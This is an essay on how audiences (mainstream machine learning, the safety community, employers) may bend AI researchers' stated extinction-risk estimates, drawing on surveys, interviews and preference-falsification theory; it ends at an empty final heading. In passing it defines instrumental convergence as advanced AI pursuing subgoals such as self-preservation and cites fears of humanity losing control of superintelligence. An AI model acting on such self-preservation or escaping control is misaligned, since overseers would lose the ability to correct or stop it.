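# Which audiences bend AI researchers' public statements about risk

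## What it means for a stated view to bend toward an audience

AI researchers disagree about extinction risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Many have publicly given a number for it, often called a "p(doom)". The If Anyone Builds It page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations that accompanies a book arguing for high risk, lists 2023 estimates of around 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 70% from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011. Other prominent figures reject such scenarios altogether.

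People who hear researchers' estimates of AI risk often suspect that the numbers depend on who is listening. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many readers took the post for a communications blunder, and many others took it for fear marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing. Both readings concern Hubinger's audience, not whether 10% is a reasonable estimate.

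Suppose a researcher works at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In one month, three people ask her how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A professor asks over coffee at a large machine-learning conference. The organiser of a safety workshop asks in front of forty people who work on catastrophic risk. Then her employer's press office asks because a reporter wants a quote.

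She believes the chance is about 10%, which is her held estimate. She gives each of the three a stated estimate, and these may differ. The gap is the stated estimate minus the held one, so it is negative when she understates the risk and positive when she overstates it. Because the gap compares her words with her own belief, it doesn't show whether she or her listeners are right about AI. Her audience is the people whose approval, money or sanctions she has in mind when she answers, even if they aren't in the room. On a podcast, for example, she may be thinking mostly of her next employer. Conformity pressure is the social or material harm she expects from stating a view the audience dislikes, apart from any argument the audience has against the view.

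The professor belongs to mainstream machine learning, meaning the university and industry researchers who publish at the big conferences and mostly do not work on AI safety. They review her papers, write her references and sit on hiring committees. The workshop belongs to the safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and forums focused on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. They can give her grants, invitations and standing. Her employer controls her salary, promotion and equity. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, so equity in the company now has a daily market price.

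Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe approval as a subsidy on what people say and disapproval as a tax. Richer and more powerful listeners can penalize speakers more heavily. Intensity also matters, and in their example five people with great conviction may exert more pressure than fifty with mild concerns. If that holds for AI researchers, a small community that cares a great deal about extinction risk could influence a speaker as much as a large field that rarely thinks about it.

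### A simple model

One line of arithmetic captures the basic idea:

stated = held + k × (audience's norm − held)

The norm is the estimate the speaker thinks her audience regards as sensible. The number k ranges from 0, where she says what she believes, to 1, where she repeats the norm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the researcher's held estimate is 10%, k is 0.5, and the norm at the conference is 1%. She says 10 + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = 5.5%, a gap of −4.5 percentage points. At the workshop, where the norm is 30%, she says 10 + 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 20%, a gap of +10 points. One person with one belief can therefore produce gaps of opposite sign, so evidence that she plays the risk down in one place doesn't rule out that she plays it up in another. Averaging her two answers doesn't recover her 10% estimate either, because the average is 12.75%.

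It is harder to work back from a statement to the estimate someone holds, because a listener who hears only "5.5%" can't distinguish our researcher from someone who sincerely believes 5.5%. Statements to two audiences would be enough if k were the same for both and the listener knew both norms. The listener could then divide the difference between the statements by the difference between the norms to get k, 14.5 / 29 = 0.5, and use k to calculate the held estimate. In practice observers guess at the norms, and k probably varies, since a tenured professor has little to fear from a hiring committee and someone with unsold shares may have a lot to fear from an employer.

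The size of a gap also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the workshop distorts her answer about twice as much as the conference does. But people who work with small probabilities often think in odds, where going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 18%. If she goes halfway to each norm on a logarithmic odds scale, she says about 3.2% at the conference and 18% at the workshop. Her odds then fall by a factor of 3.3 at the conference and rise by a factor of about 2 at the workshop, so the conference looks like the stronger influence. The signs of the gaps are the same on either scale, so they are safer to argue from than the sizes.

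Ye, Qin and colleagues published a similar formula in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (2018). They set a person's expressed opinion equal to φ times the private opinion plus (1 − φ) times the average of what the person's neighbours said in the previous round. They call φ resilience, so k is 1 − φ. The norm in their version is based on what other people say, which may differ from what those people think. They prove that in a connected network, for almost all parameter values, everyone's private and expressed opinions continue to differ. They also show that the model can reproduce the kinds of response Solomon Asch recorded in his conformity experiments of the 1950s, where some people denied an indisputable fact because everyone else in the group did. The fit to Asch's data makes the mechanism plausible, but nothing about extinction risk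 is that indisputable, so the fit doesn't show how large k is among AI researchers.

### Preference falsification

Preference falsification, the standard term for saying one thing in public and wanting another in private, comes from the economist Kuran. He defines it as conveying a preference that differs from the one a person privately holds, which is the position the person would take in a secret ballot. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that revolutions such as Iran's in 1978–79 surprise nearly everyone, including their leaders, because citizens who dislike a government hide their feelings for as long as the opposition looks weak.

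Kuran's citizen weighs reputation, the rewards and punishments that follow from a public stance, against integrity, which she loses by misrepresenting herself and loses more of as her public position moves further from her private one. The simple model follows from this trade-off under one extra assumption, that a researcher loses a(stated − held)² in integrity and b(stated − norm)² by displeasing her audience. Her total loss is smallest when she states held + b/(a + b) × (norm − held), so k is b/(a + b), the share of the combined pressure that comes from the audience.

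Kuran's 1989 model assumes that independents earn no reputation from either camp, so everyone publicly backs one side in full and people switch abruptly once the balance tips. Whether AI researchers switch abruptly or shift gradually probably depends on what they are asked for. They can adjust a stated probability by a few points, but they can only sign an open letter or not sign it. We should therefore expect sudden changes in signatures, with many people signing in the week when signing starts to look safe.

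Kuran and Sunstein distinguish "knowledge falsification", which is misreporting what one believes, from preference falsification, which is misreporting what one wants. They discuss Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Officials who endorsed reports of a huge danger there while knowing of data that made the reports suspect engaged in knowledge falsification. If they also feigned approval of a relocation plan that they thought ludicrous, that was preference falsification. A risk estimate is a belief, so an AI researcher who says 5.5% while believing 10% is engaging in knowledge falsification. Publicly backing a pause in AI development that one privately opposes is preference falsification. A researcher may do one without the other, for example by reporting her risk estimate honestly but shading what she says about policy.

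The same article describes a graduate student whose situation resembles that of the researcher with three audiences. She plays down a toxic spill in front of her sceptical advisers, then exaggerates it to reporters who are eager for a story. Kuran and Sunstein use the example to show that both statements can be insincere. Catching someone giving two different answers therefore doesn't reveal which one, if either, she believes.

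They also allow for people who enjoy disapproval, particularly when a dissident group applauds them for it. It seems simpler to treat the dissidents as such a person's audience than to give that person a negative k.

### Four things that look like conformity

Persuasion can produce the same numbers. Suppose the researcher arrives at the workshop believing 10%, hears good arguments, and leaves believing and saying 20%. Her stated estimate has moved toward the norm, but there is no gap between what she says and what she believes. Ye and colleagues separate the two processes by giving private opinion its own equation, in which it shifts toward what neighbours express but stays partly anchored to where it began. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish following others because they seem to know something from following them to win their approval. They add that the two reinforce each other. When doubters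 keep quiet, other people hear fewer doubts and may eventually have fewer of their own.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, shows how hard it is to tell deference from conformity. Axios and many others quote his estimate of the risk as 10–20%, but in 2024 he said he actually thinks it is more than 50%. He explained that he doesn't usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10–20% seemed plausible once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. If he gives weight to those opinions because they come from well-informed people, then 10–20% is his considered estimate and his public figure matches his view. If he quotes the lower range because the higher figure would sound extreme, his public figure is more than 30 points below his real estimate. His explanation leans toward deference, though someone describing conformity would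 also say "I don't say that."

Selection is a difference between groups of answers that arises because different people answered. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's post was a reply that opened by agreeing with him. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reads them as two people who take the danger seriously but disagree about whether one can go on working under it. After a departure like this, the remaining staff are on average more comfortable with the company's strategy than the whole staff was the day before, even though nobody has changed an answer. If the most worried tenth of a staff left, the average stated estimate of risk among those remaining would fall too. An outsider comparing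 staff with ex-staff would see a difference that looks just like the effect of pressure from an employer.

Tactful wording changes how an estimate sounds without changing the estimate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* asked AI leaders in private what they feared most, and nearly all named an AI-assisted pathogen. It adds that they say the same in public "in more careful ways". If a careful listener could still recover the speaker's view from the softer version, there is no gap between the stated view and the real one. But listeners can interpret the same estimate differently. Axios notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as they would the odds of a crash on a plane they are about to board.

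A stated view can also seem to bend when only the exact question has changed. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Someone who held both views and quoted one figure to sceptics and the other to worried colleagues would seem to be bending, even though both figures would be sincere.

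Legal duties of silence also shape what researchers say. A confidentiality agreement may stop a researcher from describing tests on an unreleased model, so she gives her 10% estimate without her reasons or declines to answer. She would face the same duty before any audience, including one that agreed with her. Legal duty is harder to distinguish from bending toward an audience when an employer's contract punishes criticism as such, because the contract is then a form of conformity pressure.

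The law can also compel speech. Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, and lawyers have good reason to list too much rather than too little. The passage therefore shouldn't be read as an admission of what Anthropic's staff believe, or as a sales pitch.

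The formula doesn't cover silence. A researcher who declines the press office's request gives no estimate, so there is no gap to measure, but the public record still shifts toward the views of those who did answer. The economists Morales and Samahita distinguish withholding an opinion from expressing an opinion one doesn't hold. Hinton has withheld an opinion on a related subject. He thinks machines could well have feelings such as frustration, but The Decoder reports that he kept this to himself for a time because his warning about superior AI was already meeting resistance.

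### Attributed, confidential and anonymous answers

Kuran's secret ballot suggests that we can learn the estimates people hold by asking when no audience can respond. How well speakers are protected depends on whether their answers are attributed, confidential or anonymous. An attributed answer appears under the speaker's name, so every audience can reward or punish it. Only the surveyor knows who gave a confidential answer, and not even the surveyor can tell who gave an anonymous one.

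In experiments outside AI, described in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) found that concern for social image leads college students to report different attitudes on sensitive political topics in public than in private. In *Political opinions under pressure*, a summary for Bocconi University, Orlando reports that the public statements carried 30 to 50% less information than the private ones. The participants were students in California answering charged political questions. A forecast about AI may carry less stigma, or different audiences may stigmatize opposite forecasts.

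Even a confidential answer has an audience, the researcher who hears it. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern and the University of Michigan, in which 88% said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. A student who had done this only once could still answer yes. The researchers also knew who the students were, were interested in this behaviour, and may have seemed to want a yes.

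Anonymity removes the surveyor from the audience, but it also prevents anyone from comparing a respondent's anonymous figure with her public one, so an individual's gap can't be measured. Anonymous surveys of AI researchers exist, but comparing them with signed statements means comparing groups, which reintroduces selection effects. Respondents' beliefs about whether a survey is anonymous also matter more than its label. In a small subfield, someone who has given her country, specialism and years of experience may reasonably suspect that a colleague could identify her, and answer as though her name were attached.

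## The case that mainstream machine learning pulls statements toward skepticism

Many people who worry about extinction risk suspect that their colleagues worry too, and that most of them say less than they believe. They think this is because mainstream machine learning researchers decided long ago that only cranks talk about human-level machines, and people who talk that way still get worse reviews, weaker references and less funding. On this account, a researcher who believes the risk is 20% will give a lower number, bring up a more respectable danger, or leave the question to somebody else.

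### General AI as a fringe subject

In *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said that ten or twelve years earlier, the whole idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can, was "lunatic fringe". He said that people in the field had rolled their eyes and walked away from him several times, and that some of them later applied for jobs at his company.

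According to a 2023 TIME profile, Legg used to bring up the arrival and dangers of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, because so many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He had long given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. By his account, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both thought this pretty crazy until 2023, when they changed their minds and began to predict human-level AI within five to 20 years.

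Researchers who talked about AGI around 2010 risked ridicule, but it is less clear that this made people say something different from what they believed. People who expected AGI soon were mocked whether they welcomed or feared it. The ridicule would still have kept extinction estimates down, since nobody can put a serious number on a catastrophe caused by a machine they aren't supposed to mention. But Hinton and Bengio, the most eminent doubters, seem to have meant what they said. TIME describes both as having changed their minds, and neither said they had been hiding a worry. Legg's forecast hardly changed over two decades of ridicule.

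In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to show that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had exaggerated experts' concern about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI, a scientific society for AI, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with about a decade of major contributions. AAAI asked them only when we would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

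In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had never asked experts about a threat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had himself answered that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away. Etzioni called anything that distant "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which put Russell among the experts who supposedly weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the headline from the same data could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the consequences, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic.

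Etzioni's article had also quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom by email, and then in print, for using the line. The episode is some evidence of stigma, since a leading researcher at first thought the comparison fit to publish. But the fellow who made it wanted anonymity, so open mockery apparently carried risks too.

I think the headline matters more than the insult, or at least it would to a young researcher. — 

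A student who read the magazine article would have concluded that few of her seniors saw any threat, although nobody had asked them. If she then lowered her own estimate of the risk, she would have been conforming to a norm that came from a magazine. Russell argued back under his own name, but he was already a famous professor, and Allan Dafoe taught political science at Yale, where machine-learning reviewers had no say over his career.

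IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* calls it surprising that AI researchers themselves say superhuman AI is impossible. Researchers don't often insist that their own field will fall short, which is partly why people worried about AI risk suspect that something besides argument influences these statements.

### Why a pessimist might keep quiet

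Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff mostly think superintelligence would be lethal. In 2021 he ran an anonymous survey of safety researchers. Their answers were more pessimistic than the estimates such researchers had published, and he suggested several reasons for the difference.

One pressure toward skepticism is that a person who calls a strange new danger probable sounds like a crackpot prophet, while one who calls it improbable but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist. Bensinger thought the same pressure had led many scientists and institutions to understate the danger of COVID in January and February 2020.

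He also pointed to the work that an unusual view creates. Most intellectuals assume that things will go on roughly as they are, so anyone who expects something very different has to defend that view. If a researcher on a conference panel says 2%, the moderator will probably move on, but if she says 40%, she will spend the rest of the hour explaining herself, and perhaps the following week answering emails. She might leave the number out for that reason alone, even if she enjoys criticism and nobody in the room would think less of her.

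Researchers may also stay quiet to avoid causing panic. Alarm might speed up a race between developers or lead to badly designed laws, so a pessimist has more reason than an optimist to keep quiet. A researcher who stays silent to avoid that harm isn't yielding to conformity pressure, because she would do the same if no listener could penalize her. Bensinger noted a variant that does involve conformity pressure, the fear of being accused of starting a panic.

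Other explanations on his list involve no concealment. So few people had published estimates that chance could explain a good deal. If the first to publish happened to be optimists, they may have encouraged other optimists to follow. People who are hopeful about AI are also often hopeful about public debate, so they join it more readily. These selection effects would make the public record look calm even if everyone in it were sincere.

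A fellow researcher gave rarer evidence, about his own statements. On a couple of occasions, he had talked with people who he thought would be put off by a high probability of transformative AI within ten years. He noticed afterwards that he had unintentionally given probabilities that were uncharacteristically low for him. Kuran's citizen weighs her reputation against her integrity, but this researcher recognized what he had done only in retrospect. A speaker's honest denial that she shades her numbers may therefore be weak evidence that she doesn't. His account covers only two conversations, both about when AI will arrive rather than about extinction.

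He also remembered answering 65% on a 2020 survey that he believed was anonymous. He felt uneasy giving that answer because he expected reputable people in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps heavily with the safety community, to say 10%. He was afraid of looking weird to his own side, so pressure to give low numbers doesn't have to come from mainstream machine learning.

Another participant doubted the explanation because three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's. If exposure lowered people's estimates, those surveys should have produced high figures too. Bensinger acknowledged that his employer and known pessimism might have influenced who answered his survey and how they answered.

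### Softening the message for officials

Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related complaint about safety advocates. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in 2025, he recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start within three years.

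If Soares is right, the guests were conforming to a norm they had imagined. Soares adds that such mistakes can last because listeners pick up on embarrassment. When an advocate seems ashamed of her view, they learn to treat it as shameful, and their reaction then confirms her fears.

However, the official may also have been speaking to suit the audience, since a well-known pessimist was listening at the table. People have told Soares that politicians probably just say what their supporters want to hear. He also reports that several members of Congress praised his book in private but that none would endorse it in public. This makes the advocates' caution look less foolish, since an official who agrees over dinner may still be unable to act.

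His other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industrial regulation, because annual reports seemed an unlikely request from people who expected everyone to die. He admits that the outcome fits both interpretations. Praise for the book later changed his friend's view of what Washington would tolerate, but the friend pointed out that being blunt might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

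In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares explains that he objects to content, not tone. In one of his examples of what he calls cowardly statements, someone who thinks the danger is substantial says that it deserves attention even if the chance is very small. This is close to a negative gap in the strict sense, since the listener comes away with too low an estimate. In another, someone who fears superintelligence says that we can all agree terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons, which isn't false but gives no estimate of extinction risk. Some softening, though, is ordinary consideration for the listener. One reader replied that it is a mistake to present a belief as obvious to an audience that doesn't find it obvious, because people then feel unable to push back.

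Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour put the charge more harshly in a 2023 essay titled "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". A follow-up, *on lies and liars*, reports that some readers answered that lies of omission are not lies. One argued that a witness's oath would not need to mention "the whole truth" separately if omissions already counted as lies. Whether or not they do, an advocate who talks only about Iran leaves an official with a mistaken idea of what she fears, and he would have to ask her to put a number on the risk to learn what she believes.

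### What researchers said in 2025

The most direct evidence about universities comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics. The interviews covered a narrower subject than extinction risk, namely whether AI could take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

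Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The frontier-lab researchers all engaged with the scenario and said their colleagues discussed it regularly, with encouragement from their leaders. Academics were more skeptical and had often given it little thought. One PhD student said raising such themes in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the same ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said skepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. A lab researcher said people in an academic setting can't talk about this or they will "lose funding or something".

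The student's remark is good evidence because it identifies a harm the student would suffer. The comment about funding comes from outside the university and sounds like a guess. Not all the academics who described the culture shared its conclusions. The professor told interviewers, who had promised him anonymity, that he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. The study doesn't record whether he says this to his department.

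There are also possible explanations of the divide other than pressure. A former frontier-lab researcher attributed it to experience, because people inside the labs had watched one argument for a slowdown after another turn out false. Others mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" had left academia for the labs. Legg's way of interviewing applicants would have had the same effect. Skeptics in the study suspected the labs of exaggerating for their investors. If so, the academics would be the ones speaking freely.

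Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get 25 participants, ten of whom came through professional contacts and recommendations. The first author alone coded the themes. A sample like this can show that some academics feel the stigma, but not how common the feeling is.

### Perhaps the skeptics mean it

A simpler explanation is that academics who express skepticism about AI risk do so sincerely. They may have heard the arguments and found them weak, or never come across them.

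Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested part of this. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and less than a tenth were safety researchers. The survey collected no personal information, so respondents had little reason to tailor their answers to an audience.

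Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas, instrumental convergence, is the argument that advanced AI systems would pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem itself.

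People who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. It is also unclear whether familiarity causes worry, because worried people seek out safety papers.

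The survey included a small experiment. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about technological danger, including one by Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Views barely changed, and Field found no clear effect of any passage. If people were skeptical only because they hadn't heard the argument, one would expect Russell's passage to have had more effect. But this was a weak test, since the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

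Some respondents were scornful in their written comments, even with no colleague watching. One compared the reasoning in a passage to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of extrapolating computer power until it matches the brain. Another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A third wrote that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to extrapolate from a trend. This suggests that their skepticism is sincere, and that a PhD student who is worried about AI risk has reason to expect scorn from her department.

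Still, only a minority dismissed the risks outright. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated may sound dismissive to a pessimist and alarmist to a colleague, even when telling both exactly what they believe. The 77% is probably too high for the field as a whole because people interested in safety were more likely to answer, as Field acknowledges.

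Bensinger himself has since said that the most common view in machine learning is closer to not having thought much about the risk than to a settled belief that it is tiny. Many researchers may have no stable estimate for the formula to start from. Such researchers would give one number in a survey and another a month later, and a difference between either number and a remark at a conference would be little evidence of pressure.

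### After September 2026

By the public debate in September 2026, the subject that used to make people walk away from Legg had reached a very large audience. The resignation post that started the debate drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. That week, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most people could die as a result. Expressing such views evidently no longer rules a person out of a senior position at the frontier labs.

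The reaction to Evan Hubinger's estimate is harder to interpret. People who called his post a gaffe assumed that somebody in his job should keep such a number to himself, while those who called it marketing assumed that alarm is good for business. Legg's listeners had treated the belief itself as ridiculous, whereas these critics mostly objected to his stating it publicly. They were also reacting to a company, and reviewers at a machine-learning conference might judge an academic differently.

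After Hinton and Bengio spoke out about AI risk in 2023, Asterisk's *Why Worry?* described a backlash that used words like "hysteria" and "science fiction", along with a fair question about whether to trust people whose livelihoods depend on AI or on protecting others from it. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that most people had moved on.

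In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, blames the earlier backlash on alarmists. He writes that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and recommends a sober, pragmatic manner instead. Soares could accept that, since he wants the content to be plain and doesn't object to a sober manner. A researcher who calmly puts the risk at 20% would satisfy both. Their advice conflicts only if that figure sounds like science fiction however calmly she states it, which was Bensinger's worry in 2021.

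The subject has become easier to raise in universities. ICML, another of the field's largest conferences, included a workshop on recursive self-improvement in its 2026 programme, so a topic that one PhD student thought would make them look like a crackpot now has an official place there. But presenting a paper on self-improving AI is very different from telling a hiring committee that AI will probably kill everyone. The interviews with academics took place a year before the September debate, so they don't show how saying that would affect a student now.

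## The case that the safety community pulls statements toward alarm

A researcher who leaves a university department for a safety organisation may find that the pressure to play down risk becomes pressure to emphasise it. Many of her new colleagues took their jobs because they think AI could kill everyone, as did many of the people who review her grant applications or choose whom to invite to retreats. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, a funder may reasonably ask why he should pay her to reduce it.

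Critics who make this case say that jobs, grants, invitations and standing go to people who treat the danger as large and near. If a newcomer puts the risk at 2%, her colleagues regard 25% as sensible, and k is 0.5, she will move halfway toward their figure and say 13.5%, which is 11.5 points above what she believes. The community will also sound more alarmed if she instead defers to her colleagues' judgment, keeps quiet or finds other work, but in those cases she won't have misreported her view.

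### Funding and early arrival

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, made an early version of the charge in 2019, when she called the claim that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years a scam. Although a forecast of when AGI will arrive isn't a risk estimate, anyone who expects it sooner has reason to give a higher chance of catastrophe within ten years. A danger ten years off is also easier to raise money for than one 60 years off.

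Taylor heard an AI organisation say that AGI was probably coming within 20 years, and that it was keeping many of its reasons secret because they would help other people build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. She also reported that a well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, on the grounds that getting people to think them through might speed up AGI.

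The rest of Taylor's evidence came from outside the safety community. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. When Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, some American computer scientists overstated the threat to get more federal funding, as colleagues later admitted privately. Taylor also collected hostile replies to Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning. Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, replied that he and others had long been saying the same thing and were trying to fix the problem, while Marcus only criticised.

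From this, Taylor inferred that money goes to people who promise AGI soon, and that a field that ignores critics until they offer their own solution will keep its optimistic timelines. She thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. If so, they believe the estimates they state, and the distortion occurs when they form those beliefs.

The replies to Marcus are weak evidence about the safety community. They came from mainstream machine learning, and Taylor later added a note that some of the people who wrote them publicly argued against short timelines. The advice to keep quiet about technical arguments is more relevant, but it would also silence someone with a good argument that AGI was near, so it's hard to say whether it makes public statements more or less alarming overall. One critic replied that most of the people he knew who were pushing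 short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of Taylor's targets were professors. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but objected to using "lie" and "scam" for honest reports of biased reasoning. Nonprofits also raise money, so his point about who was pushing short timelines weakens her funding explanation but doesn't refute it.

Taylor doubted that AGI would come within 20 years, and the speed of AI progress since 2019 counts against that doubt. But it doesn't show that the people she criticised based their forecasts on good reasoning.

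### Who supplies the arguments

In 2023 Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, explained why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. His own estimate was around 10%. His main complaint was that the available arguments were a skewed selection, because a small, clever community had spent years producing reasons to fear AI and no comparable community had spent years looking for reasons not to.

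A teammate compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk must be below one in a million will rarely spend a career in the field arguing against it. She will work on something else, and her objections will stay undeveloped, so full-time believers can easily rebut them. The believers then sincerely feel that they win every argument. This makes "we have answered all the objections" weaker evidence than it feels to them, but it doesn't show that their view is wrong. The teammate pointed out that defenders of evolution were similarly well stocked with answers to creationists.

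Sempere also described social pressure, some of which he had felt himself. Nate Soares had argued that estimating AI risk by splitting it into steps and multiplying their probabilities is biased toward low answers. Six steps at 80% each, for example, come to about 26%. Sempere felt that people around him wanted him to accept this argument outright, when he would have preferred to give it some weight. He had also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to raise their estimates of the risk. At a social event, he had met someone who put doom by 2070 at 96% despite doing badly on a tool that checks whether people's confidence matches how often they are right.

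He inferred that community leaders in the Bay Area treat short timelines and high risk as the rational position, which gives newcomers a strong incentive to be persuaded. That may be true, but people who move there might also change their minds because they spend their days with researchers who know the subject well. Or the people who move may be those whose estimates were already rising.

The most damaging testimony in Sempere's essay came from a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. After leaving, the co-founder wrote that there had been a background aim, usually consciously hidden, of getting participants scared about AI risk and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. Sempere had attended a youth camp that the organisation ran until 2019, and he thought that taking people out of their normal lives made them more receptive to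 strange ideas, right or wrong. A reader who had been to two of the workshops, in 2013 and 2018, said neither had seemed dishonest. Even if the co-founder is right that the organisers hid their aim, a participant who went home frightened and said so was still reporting what she believed.

That reader also thought the wider culture pushes harder in the other direction. The idea of machines overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction, and he needed time and like-minded company before he could consider it without recoiling. Sempere's pliable newcomer and this reader's better-equipped one go through the same experience and would probably report the same change in their estimates.

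The discussion under the essay included a reason to inflate estimates that doesn't depend on pleasing anyone. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, wrote that people who know a lot about AI often give high numbers. The staff member took their arguments seriously, then lowered the result because of worries like Sempere's, ending near 5%. The staff member added that this discounting may reward people in the Bay Area for giving more extreme figures. If listeners halve every estimate, a researcher who wants them to believe her own 20% has to say 40%. Her gap is then +20 points, and her audience may well dislike the number. Another commenter agreed that such an incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it.

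Another reader doubted the 5% figure. The unknowns in this subject span several orders of magnitude, so one would expect answers ranging from one in 20 to one in a million, yet hardly anyone gave figures like 0.1%. The reader suspected that people were using 5% to mean "can't rule it out". If so, some of the moderate estimates are also too high, which is easy to miss because 5% sounds cautious next to 80%.

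### What criticism costs

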